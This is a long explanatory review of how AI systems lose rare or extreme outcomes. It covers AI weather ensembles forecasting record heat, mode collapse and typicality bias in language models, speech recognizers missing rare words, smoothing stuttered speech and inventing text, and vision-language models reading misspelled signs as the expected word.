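On 19 July 2022, London broke its temperature record during a European heatwave. The observed temperature was higher than every member of the IFS ensemble in the forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles still gave substantial probability to values near it. For Brussels, the AI ensembles at first predicted too much heat but corrected this closer to the day.

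### Two versions of the truth

These studies mostly evaluate forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather on a grid, because weather stations don't cover the whole globe. One such reconstruction is ERA5, which ECMWF produces with a fixed, older version of its model. Another is the HRES analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which each HRES forecast starts. The analysis has a finer resolution than ERA5 and comes from a newer version of the model.

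The two reference datasets, ERA5 and the HRES analysis, often disagree about extremes. In Wessel and colleagues' data for 2022, ERA5 had 622,799 record cases and the HRES analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both.

Van Velthoven and colleagues showed how much this matters using the single forecasts for 2020. They selected heat records with ERA5, then measured the errors of the same two-day forecasts against each reference. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in °C.

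| Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against the HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES is the worst of the four against ERA5 and the best against its own analysis. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues judged the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the HRES analysis, a common practice meant to be fair to both. This combination favours HRES in the table, 0.87 to 1.42. They also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES analysis, and HRES still did better. Its lead for temperature therefore depends heavily on the reference. For wind, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that HRES had smaller errors on observed records whichever reference they used, which is harder to dismiss.

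The ensemble results also depend on the reference data used to score the forecasts. Against the HRES analysis, three of the four AI ensembles in *Beyond the record* generally did worse than the IFS ensemble at the heat record itself. The exception was WeatherNext 2, whose developers had fine-tuned it on the HRES analysis. Most of the AI ensembles did better than the IFS ensemble when records were broken by wider margins. Wessel and colleagues used the HRES analysis as their main reference. When they switched to ERA5, the IFS ensemble moved ahead on the Brier score for records forecast three days out.

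Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% at three days ahead and 19% at three and a half days, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. Station readings also feed into both references, but neither AI model was trained directly on this collection. This makes the advantage for heat fairly convincing, but there is no similar check for the wind results.

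### Whether the models lacked the information

An averaged forecast can indicate the chance of a record even if it never predicts one. If the record is 41 °C and temperatures exceed it after 6.7% of forecasts of 38 °C, a forecaster who knows this can treat a forecast of 38 °C as a 6.7% chance of a new record.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) did this systematically for forecasts from 2020. For each place and lead time, they replaced each forecast with a distribution based on the weather that had followed similar forecasts. They required only that a higher forecast never lead to a lower distribution. After this step, GraphCast and FuXi gave more information about extremes than HRES in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds.

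Averaging had therefore hidden useful evidence that the AI models had detected. But the conversion was made with the same observations later used to evaluate it, so it shows how much information was available, and a weather service would recover less in practice. The conversion also can't distinguish a predictable day from an uncertain one if the averaged forecast is 38 °C on both. An ensemble can, because its members' forecasts differ more when the outcome is less certain.

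The success of AI ensembles in forecasting weather beyond local records is evidence that AI models aren't generally unable to predict it, but it doesn't prove that sampling made the difference. The ensembles also differ from the earlier models in design, starting conditions and training data. WeatherNext 2, for example, was trained on weather up to 2021. A local record may also resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data.

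Wessel and colleagues suggest retraining the models without extreme events to see how far they can extrapolate beyond their training data. Researchers could isolate the effect of averaging by training the same network on the same data to produce either averaged or sampled forecasts, then comparing the results on record-breaking weather. U-Cast already comes close to this, because its developers train it first on absolute error and then briefly on CRPS. Testing it before and after the second stage would show how much the switch to CRPS affects its forecasts of records.

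## Why language models favour typical text

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next, and its basic training on large amounts of text rewards accurate probabilities, including small ones. If a program drew each word at random with these probabilities, rare wording would turn up about as often as it does in real text. But most programs favour the likelier words when choosing. The further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant also tends to concentrate probability on fewer words.

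### From probabilities to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score z for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Xie and Xie describe the usual adjustment, which divides every score by a number called the temperature, τ:

p(i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

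At a temperature of τ = 1, the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Any other temperature raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose only two words could come next, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. A temperature of 0.5 squares these to 0.81 and 0.01, so the less likely word's probability falls to 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%.

The table shows what happens to one of two options at different temperatures.

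| Temperature | Option at 10% | Option at 40% | Option at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 4.2% | 36% | 95.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 31% | 98.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.002% | 12% | 99.998% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Greedy decoding, the limit as the temperature approaches zero, always takes the most probable token. Other methods cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable ones, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. If one word has a probability of 90% and another has 10%, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only the first, so the second never appears.

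Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word at each step, doesn't always produce the most likely sentence. Suppose a sentence starts with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, but only one can follow B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a sentence with a probability of 6%, while the sentence starting with B has a probability of 40%. Beam search, an approximate search for the most probable answer, keeps several of the best partial sentences at each step, so it would find the B sentence.

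Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the B sentence's chance from 40% to 31%, because the probabilities are squared one word at a time. Squaring the probabilities of whole sentences would instead raise that chance to 82%. As with the blank images among the handwritten digits, a single alternative gains when the rest of the probability is split among many versions.

Developers accept the loss of variety because more likely answers are often better. *When are likely answers right?* found that an answer's probability often correlates with its correctness, though this depends on the task, the model and the decoding method. Methods that sharpen the probabilities of whole answers often produced more correct answers than sampling at a low temperature.

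### How preference training can favour familiar text

Even at a temperature of 1, assistants produce less varied text than people do. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) had Llama and Mistral models continue the openings of Wikipedia and news articles, or the titles of questions from an online forum. On most measures of sentence structure and readability, the generated texts varied less than the human ones and had fewer extreme cases. The depth of grammatical structure was a partial exception.

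Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this loss to the people who rate responses. After basic training, developers commonly collect ratings of alternative responses and train the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar text and to judge easily read text as truer. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference typicality bias and write the reward as

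r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y a response and r_true the response's actual quality. The base model, before this training, gives the response a probability of π_ref(y | x), and α is the strength of the bias. (Their version also has a noise term, which cancels out.)

Training looks for new probabilities π that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the base model:

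maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's responses, and β sets how heavily it counts. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. This requires r − β log(π/π_ref) to be the same for every response, which gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Substituting the biased reward turns the bias into an extra power of π_ref:

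π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Any positive α makes γ greater than one, which favours responses that were already common. If α equals β, the probabilities are squared, and when one response has a probability of 10% and the other 90%, the rarer one falls to 1.2%. This sharpening occurs even at a temperature setting of 1, because it is now part of the model.

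To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from the HelpSteer dataset, each pair answering the same prompt and having the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised a response's chance of being preferred by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other datasets, one of them rated by GPT-4 rather than people, the preferred response was the more typical one in about 52% to 62% of pairs.

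This is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't establish how large γ is. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Two equally correct responses can also differ in clarity, so raters may sometimes have preferred typical text because it was better written.

Preference training also can't explain the whole loss. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by one model, Tulu, at successive stages of training. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example responses and 10.8% after preference training, so about 70% of the drop came before preference training. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the fixed templates that mark who is speaking in a conversation also make responses more alike, even at high temperatures.

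### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five and the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues reason that a model with mode collapse gives its most typical response to any prompt, and that the most typical response to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a varied set.

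They compared it with asking for one response at a time and with asking for a plain list. For creative writing, their score is 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between responses. They also asked 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, and counted how many of the possible answers appeared in 100 responses.

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes | Possible answers found |
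|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 11.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% | 10% |
| A list | 18.3% | 29.6% | 58.8% | 64% |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9% | 34.7% | 62.5% | 67% |

Verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one response. With Tulu after preference training, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's variety, while the ordinary prompt kept 23.8%. On questions with many answers, the share of correct responses fell from 100% to 96%. Larger models gained more variety, while the basic version of the method lowered the quality of smaller models' writing.

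Much of the gain comes from asking for a list, particularly for jokes and factual questions. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little or no further benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when asked for a plain list and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

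### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose among five numbers with equal probability, in 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1. It gave the same number in 94.3% of them. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%.

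When the prompt specified 70% A and 30% B, GPT-4o answered A every time, but it gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution in a single call. Across five such tasks, the descriptions had an average total-variation distance of 0.03 from the target, compared with 0.43 to 0.52 for eight ways of asking for one answer per call.

Raising the temperature can't fix this. For some targets, the scores of the top two tokens differed by more than 14. A 70/30 split needs a difference of about 0.85, so the temperature would have to be near 17. The service allows at most 2.

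Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from American opinion surveys without including the real results in the prompt. They had the model answer each question as 100 different people, a common way of simulating a survey, and the combined answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real ones. When they instead asked once for the whole population's answers, the distance fell to 0.22. In repeated calls, the same simulated person gave the same answer every time in 57% of the cases tested. An opinion can therefore be missing from a simulated survey even though the model includes it when it estimates the results directly.

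The severity of the problem varies between models. When five other models had to choose evenly among five numbers, each model's most common answer made up between 46% (GPT-5.4) and 100% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of its calls. Even the lowest figure is more than twice the 20% that an even choice would give.

Jang and colleagues also followed the OLMo-2 model through its training. Its average distance from the target distributions was 0.24 for the base model and rose at each of three later stages, to 0.44. In another model, extra training on code didn't worsen sampling, but training to follow instructions did. Instruction training also worsened sampling in a Mistral model whose developers describe no preference training, which is further evidence that typicality bias is only one of the causes.

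### Models that vary too much

Further training doesn't always reduce variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt match. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of a match is

C = p₁² + p₂² + …

They divided the model's C by the C of the human answers. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it varies more than they do.

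They tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth had a ratio close to 1. For computer programs, they measured structural similarity instead of exact matches, and the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Two models produced more varied programs than people had written for the same problems.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a specific kind of data, moved ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1. After training on about 3,000 survey answers, every combination of model and survey had a typical ratio within 10% of the human level. Training on much smaller sets could make the ratio worse. On one survey, the ratio for the model that had started near 1 rose to 2.22 before it fell back towards 1.

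These results are compatible with those of Jang and colleagues because the two kinds of training reward different things. Real survey answers contain each opinion about as often as people hold it, so a model has to learn those proportions to predict the answers well. Training an assistant to give one preferred answer does not reward it for learning how common the alternatives are.

A ratio near 1 doesn't guarantee that a model still gives rare answers, though. If 96% of people give one answer and 4% give another, a model that never gives the second has a ratio of only 1.08. A model that swapped the two percentages would have a ratio of exactly 1.

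### When output becomes input

Small losses can accumulate when models learn from text that other models wrote. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analysed this with n-gram models, which predict each word from a few preceding ones. If a word makes up a share p of the text and a model generates a new batch of M words, the word is missing from the batch with probability

(1 − p)^M

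A word that occurs once in 100,000 words has a 30% chance of being absent from a batch of 120,000. If the next model learns only from that batch, the word is permanently lost. Rare words keep the same average share from one generation to the next, but some become more common by chance while others disappear, so the loss occurs even without any bias against them. A model also loses rare phrases, because once it has lost the longer context for a phrase, it falls back on shorter, more generic patterns.

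Sharpening adds a bias to this random loss. If each model generated text at a temperature of 0.5 and the next model learned the resulting proportions exactly, an option at 10% would fall to 1.2% after one round and 0.015% after two.

Researchers call the damage from repeated retraining "model collapse". Mode collapse is a different problem, which can occur in a single model that was never trained on another model's output. The best-known demonstration of model collapse is a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues. Skobelev and colleagues cite it for the finding that this kind of retraining removes the rare parts of the original data. Riis cites work in which continuing to add real data prevented the decline, and shows that selecting texts for quality, correctness or novelty can preserve structure that unfiltered reuse loses. The proofs cover n-gram models, and Riis doesn't claim that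 modern language models follow the same equations.

Details can also disappear without retraining. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau connected an image generator to a captioning program and repeatedly fed each one's output to the other. Elgammal (2026), in *‘Visual elevator music’*, describes a run that began with a prime minister studying documents and trying to win support for a fragile peace deal. It ended with an image of an empty, formal room. Other runs converged on a few generic scenes, such as city skylines and pastoral landscapes, however much randomness the researchers allowed.

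Elgammal notes that any switch between pictures and words loses details, whether a person or a machine makes it. This loss alone wouldn't explain why the images became generic, but common details can return because the model fills gaps with details that were common in its training data. Suppose each pass has a 10% chance of removing any given detail. If a missing common detail has a 10% chance of returning on each pass and a missing rare one has a 0.1% chance, the common detail will eventually be present in half of the images and the rare one in about 1%. Running the same loop with human artists and caption writers would show how much of the convergence comes from the models.

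### Lost variety and lost details

The final image in the image loops can be compared with the first prompt, which mentioned a prime minister who is missing from the image. Most of the other experiments measure variety across many outputs. A request for a joke or a random number has no source to preserve, so a repetitive answer doesn't lose any details from one.

Sharpening can protect a rare detail when the source makes it clear. If a speaker pronounces a rare word distinctly and the model gives it a probability of 90%, a temperature of 0.5 raises this to 98.8%. The same setting cuts the probability from 10% to 1.2% if the recording is unclear. A rare detail is at risk when the model still gives it a low probability after taking the source into account.

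Typicality bias makes such a detail harder to preserve through training. Suppose the base model produces a faithful version with an odd detail 10% of the time and a smoother, wrong version 90% of the time. Without the bias, the reward for accuracy has to multiply the odds of the faithful version by 9 to make the two equally likely. With the bias at γ = 2, the required factor is 81. Raters who check responses against the source might reward accuracy that strongly, but raters who see only fluent text have no reason to.

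A detailed source also supplies variety. When Xie and Xie gave ChatGPT complete scientific abstracts to polish, instead of only their subjects or titles, the results were nearly as varied as the originals. This doesn't show whether each abstract kept its unusual findings.

Lost variety is therefore evidence of a mechanism that could make a summary omit a minority opinion or an image editor replace an unusual word, but it doesn't prove that either happens. Jang and colleagues exclude summarization and translation from their conclusions. A direct test would be to give a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same documents, with known rare details, and count how many of those details each model keeps.

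## Rare words and disfluent speech in automatic transcripts

Researchers can measure how often a speech recognizer misses rare words by having people read a known text aloud and comparing the transcript with it. In a study from October 2026, one recognizer missed 1.5% of the common words in audiobook recordings but 32.9% of the very rare ones. Recognizers can also smooth out speech that differs from their training data, such as stuttering, and some produce whole sentences when nobody is speaking.

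### Sound and expectation

Older recognizers had a separate part for each step. As McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, explains, an acoustic model turned the audio into speech sounds, a pronunciation model combined the sounds into words, and a language model predicted which words were likely to come next. Newer systems, including OpenAI's Whisper, usually do all of this in one network. In either case, Bayes' rule describes the ideal calculation for each word:

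P(word | sound, earlier words) ∝ P(sound | word, earlier words) · P(word | earlier words)

The last factor is the prior, which can outweigh the sound. In a study of stuttering described below, one person said "to callier center" and a recognizer wrote "to calgary center". If the sound were five times as likely when the word was Callier, but Calgary were 100 times as likely in that position, the odds would be 20 to 1 in favour of Calgary, a probability of about 95%.

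A single network doesn't keep these two factors apart. Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, write the probability of a whole transcript Y, given the audio X, as

P(Y | X) = ∏ P(Y_t | Y_0, …, Y_{t−1}; X)

where Y_t is the token at position t. The system then looks for the most probable transcript, for example with beam search, which puts rare words at the disadvantage described earlier. A wrong word then becomes part of the context for the words after it.

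Speech recognizers trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) predict each piece of text from the audio alone, without using the earlier text.

### Words that another recognizer transcribed

The October study, *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* by Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), was originally about programs that read text aloud. Developers often test these programs by running the synthetic speech through a recognizer, but an error could then come from either system. To measure the recognizers' share of the errors, Borodin and colleagues ran the recognizers OWSM v3.1, wav2vec 2.0 (which uses CTC) and a recent version of Whisper on human recordings of the same sentences.

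The audio consisted of 500 sentences from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and 200 recordings from FLEURS, which contains more names and numbers. Very rare words are those that occur less than about once in three million words of ordinary text, and common words are those that occur at least 30 times per million. The table shows the share of words missing from the transcripts.

| Word frequency | LibriSpeech: OWSM | LibriSpeech: all three | FLEURS: OWSM | FLEURS: all three |
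|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very rare | 32.9% | 21.6% | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| Rare | 8.9% | 4.3% | 27.0% | 11.9% |
| Medium | 4.7% | 1.4% | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| Common | 1.5% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 1.3% |

The other two recognizers did little better on the very rare LibriSpeech words. Whisper missed 31.8% of them and wav2vec 2.0 missed 30.3%. But for 54% of all the LibriSpeech words that OWSM missed, at least one of the others got the word right from the same recording. So the recordings often contained enough evidence to identify words that OWSM missed, though the other recognizers may have guessed some of them mainly from context.

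The 54% covers words of every frequency. For very rare words, the table implies that another recognizer got only about a third of OWSM's misses right. All three recognizers missed the rest, and the study can't show why. Some recordings may be unclear, but recognizers can also share a bias. For example, all three changed the dialect word "hisself" to "himself". A shared error therefore doesn't prove that the sound was missing.

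Some words can't be identified by sound alone. When a program read "stile" aloud, OWSM usually wrote "style", which sounds the same. Only the context can show that the speaker means steps over a fence, so good expectations about words can also help a system transcribe a rare one correctly. A test with human listeners could distinguish errors caused by unclear recordings from those caused by shared bias, but Borodin and colleagues didn't run one. They also used only English read from a text, and their FLEURS recordings contained just 60 very rare words.

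Developers may not notice such losses because the standard score counts all words equally. The word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. On speech from YouTube videos, Huber and Waibel found that an older version of Whisper had an error rate of 48.1% on rare words but only 5.8% overall.

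### Giving the recognizer a list of expected words

People often know some of the rare words in advance, such as the names of everyone at a meeting. Huber and Waibel tested several ways to give these words to a transcription system. One method adds each listed word or phrase to Whisper's vocabulary as a single token, so the network can output it whole. Three newer systems, built on large language models, take the list as part of a text prompt. The table shows error rates on the rare words in the YouTube recordings.

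| System | No list | Only the rare words in the clip | Those words plus 250 irrelevant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with added vocabulary | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 56.8% | 24.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.6% | 5.1% | 27.0% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 60.2% | 4.2% | 27.9% |

The middle column is unrealistic because the list reveals which rare words the clip contains. The last column is closer to real use. The list doesn't change the recording, so when Whisper picked the right word from more than 250 candidates, it must have relied largely on the sound. This suggests that most of these rare words were recoverable from the audio, although choosing from a random list is easier than choosing from the whole language.

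The gain was smaller for company earnings calls, where the list with 250 irrelevant words cut Whisper's rare-word error from 18.7% to 11.2%. A list without the right words raised the error to 29.0%, and most of the extra errors were insertions of listed words that nobody had said. Asking Qwen3-Omni to first remove unlikely words from the list helped the newer systems, lowering VibeVoice-ASR's error on the earnings calls from 16.4% to 12.1%.

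A list of expected words doesn't help with a name that nobody anticipated. Even for listed words, *Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues* (2026) reports that errors remain when the spelling or pronunciation is unusual. The paper's remedy is to add similar-sounding common words as hints, such as "sheriff" for the start of "Shelley".

### "I I want to uhmm go"

A person who stutters might say "I I want to uhmm go". A verbatim transcript keeps the repetition and the filler, while an intended transcript has only "I want to go". In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) scored 11 speech recognizers against both kinds of transcript, using 3,430 clips from interviews with people who stutter. The table gives the word error rates and ranks of the five that did best against intended transcripts.

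| Recognizer | Uses earlier text | Error against intended | Error against verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | Yes | 13.9% (1st) | 22.0% (2nd) |
| Whisper large-v3 | Yes | 16.1% (2nd) | 25.0% (3rd) |
| NVIDIA Transducer | Yes | 23.8% (3rd) | 28.3% (6th) |
| NVIDIA Fast Conformer | No | 25.6% (4th) | 25.5% (4th) |
| NVIDIA CTC | No | 27.4% (5th) | 17.2% (1st) |

The best system for verbatim transcripts came only fifth for intended ones. Toyin and colleagues attribute this to how the recognizers predict text. A network that uses the earlier text can replace an unclear or repeated sound with whatever would normally come next, while a CTC network stays closer to the sound. Training data is a less likely explanation, because NVIDIA trained most of its models on the same data. But the Fast Conformer also uses CTC, and its output was no closer to verbatim transcripts than to intended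 ones, so the prediction method can't be the only cause.

Smoothing can also change what the person meant. One speaker said "just kind of bur bureaucratic stuff", and Canary wrote "just kind of your bureaucratic self". An intended transcript would have dropped the fragment "bur", but Canary turned it into a common word and also replaced "stuff". A score based on similarity of meaning may not reveal such errors. The transcript "to calgary center" got a BERTScore of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match, even though the name was wrong.

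The right transcript depends on its purpose. People dictating a letter or giving a command to a voice assistant usually want a transcript of what they meant to say. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, asked six people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, to choose among versions of a sentence. All six preferred the cleanest one, but some people earlier in their recovery were also interested in a less polished version that would show their progress.

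Leaving out a repeated word is harmless in dictation, but clinicians may need a record of every hesitation. Speech therapists use repetitions to judge how severe a stutter is and which words cause trouble. Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024) explain in *CrisperWhisper* that fillers such as "um" can also indicate mental effort and difficulty in planning speech. They cite earlier work that used the timing of speech alone to distinguish four types of aphasia fairly accurately.

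### Asking for one kind of transcript

CrisperWhisper is a version of Whisper that Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag trained further on verbatim transcripts. On AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, it had an error rate of 9.7% against verbatim transcripts, compared with 16.8% for Whisper. It also matched Whisper on audiobooks, which have few hesitations to transcribe. But it couldn't switch to the intended style, which leaves hesitations out.

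*Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger, 2026) explains why Whisper sometimes transcribes a hesitation and sometimes drops it. Whisper's training data mixed verbatim transcripts with intended ones, which leave out disfluencies, and didn't label which was which. This also distorts Whisper's scores, and on the AMI meeting corpus about 60% of its reported error came from differences in transcription style rather than lost content.

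Their solution was to add tags to Whisper that specify which style it should produce. They trained it in two stages on recordings paired with both kinds of transcript. In the first stage, they adjusted only the tags and a few other new tokens. They measured the results with F1, which reaches 100% only if the system marks every disfluency and adds no false ones.

| Stage | English disfluencies (F1) | German disfluencies (F1) |
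|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper | 12% | 10% |
| Only new tokens trained | 53% | 79% |
| Decoder (the part that produces text) also trained | 91% | 94% |

All the verbatim training data was in English, and the first stage left the original network unchanged, so Whisper must already have been able to detect many German hesitations, even though it seldom transcribed them. The German test had only 202 recordings, and the disfluencies in them were planned, so natural stuttering may be harder.

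The system can also take a clean transcript and add the disfluencies it finds in the recording. Wagner and colleagues tested this on 1,342 meeting clips containing rare words that they expected a recognizer to miss. The system got 6.8% of these words right from the recording alone and 96.1% when it also had the clean transcript. It was mostly copying the words from the transcript, so someone can correct the names first and then have the system add the disfluencies.

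Speech recognizers can learn to leave out more than hesitations. Nozawa, Masuko and Taniguchi (2024), in *Enhancing Large Language Model-based Speech Recognition by Contextualization*, trained one largely on Japanese television recordings whose transcripts omitted some of the speech. The recognizer left out parts of what people said when its prompt resembled those used with the television recordings.

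### Adapting to unclear speech

Dysarthria makes speech slurred or irregular because damage to the nervous system weakens control of the muscles. It doesn't affect a person's knowledge of language. Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, tested a small version of Whisper on eight people with dysarthria. Its average word error rate was 71%, ranging from 7% for the person with the mildest symptoms to 149% for the person with the most severe. (The rate can exceed 100% because it counts inserted words.)

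Raja and colleagues then trained Whisper further on each person's recordings, changing different parts of the network. Adapting only the decoder reduced the average error to 54%. Adapting only the encoder, which processes the sound, reduced it to 37%, and adapting both did no better. The main problem was therefore how Whisper interpreted the sound. It had learned how words sound from typical speakers, so even if it had predicted likely words perfectly, it would have combined those predictions with poor information from the audio.

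Training the encoder on other people with dysarthria also helped, cutting the error to 49% without any recordings of the person being transcribed. Adding that person's recordings brought it down to 37% on average, the same as using their recordings alone. The study's headline figure of 33% comes from choosing the best of several models for each speaker, which probably makes it optimistic. The main benefit of training on other people was that the model needed less data from each person. With 128 of their recordings, it did slightly better than a model trained on 256 without that step.

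These results come from only eight people and about two hours of speech. They show that the recordings contained much more usable information than Whisper had extracted, but even the adapted versions made about one error for every three words.

### Sentences that nobody said

Whisper can also make the opposite error and add text. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 test on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia. Whisper invented phrases or sentences in its transcripts of 187 recordings (1.4%). When one person said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added instructions for mixing softened butter in a bowl. About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false web address.

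Silence contains no evidence for any particular words, so any words a speech recognizer produces from it come from the language patterns it learned in training. This could explain why some transcripts ended with thanks for watching, as many online videos do. But other invented passages were far from typical, including one that mentioned a "terror knife" and the killing of a number of people.

Invented text was more common in transcripts of people with aphasia (1.7%) than of the other speakers (1.2%), and people with aphasia also paused much more. Within each group, however, recordings whose transcripts contained invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest, so pauses probably aren't the whole explanation.

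When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, Whisper invented text in only 12. It had done so in 312 of 374 earlier runs on the same 187 recordings, so chance can't explain the drop, which the researchers attribute to a Whisper update. They found no comparable inventions in five competing services and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI.

*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, found that three newer recognizers, Qwen3-ASR, Funasr-ASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25–29% of recordings that contained only noise. Whisper still does this too. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that its large-v3 version produced text for 87% of their recordings without speech. These recordings contained no speech, so the rates don't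 apply to ordinary conversations.

Several remedies work well. Aparin and colleagues reduced the 87% to 27% by adjusting Whisper's internal signals while it ran, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that further training on recordings without speech, paired with empty transcripts, achieved a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy. CrisperWhisper, whose training also included recordings without speech, produced no harmful inventions on the files from Koenecke and colleagues, although it repeated itself on 10 of them.

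A simpler remedy is to delete from transcripts the phrases that Whisper most often invents, which *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collected. But *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) warns that such filters miss newly invented phrases and may delete real speech that contains the collected phrases. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that other developers also train new recognizers on Whisper's transcripts, and that these recognizers can inherit its faults.

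## Unusual spellings and altered images read as the expected ones

When text or a picture contains something unusual, AI systems often report what would normally be there. Print and pictures allow a stricter test than speech, because researchers can check that people can see the unusual detail. A speech recognizer may get a rare word wrong because the recording was unclear. In a 2025 test with pictures of five-legged dogs and three-legged birds, five leading systems gave the right number of legs only about 2% of the time. Other systems correct misspelled signs that they should copy, or modernize the spelling of old books.

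### How a vision-language model reads an image

Most of these systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which take pictures and text as input and produce text. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes the three main parts of a VLM. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a connector converts these into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model generates the answer one token at a time.

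Expectations can come from more than one source. The language model has learned from text which words and spellings are common, and that dogs have four legs. Training on captioned pictures also links the look of a dog to facts about dogs. Conventional optical character recognition (OCR) programs, such as Tesseract, work mainly from the shapes of characters and rely much less on language.

Expectations are useful when the print is unclear. Suppose a sign beside a dolphin reads "dolphiin", but "dolphin" is a million times as likely before the letters are considered. If the print is sharp, the image might be a billion times as likely if the sign says "dolphiin" as if it says "dolphin", which makes "dolphiin" 1,000 times as likely overall. Blurring might reduce that billion to ten, which makes "dolphin" 100,000 times as likely. An ideal reader would therefore read the sharp sign as "dolphiin"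 and the blurred one as "dolphin". A model that reads the sharp sign as "dolphin" is giving too much weight to its prior expectation or too little to the visible letters.

### Misspelled signs in matching scenes

Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, tested this with 781 generated images. For each image, they misspelled an ordinary word, for example by doubling, deleting or swapping letters. An image generator drew the misspelling on a sign, label or product in a scene that suggested the ordinary word. The correct spelling appeared nowhere in the image. To exclude illegible text, they checked that the misspelling was legible in a crop that showed none of the scene.

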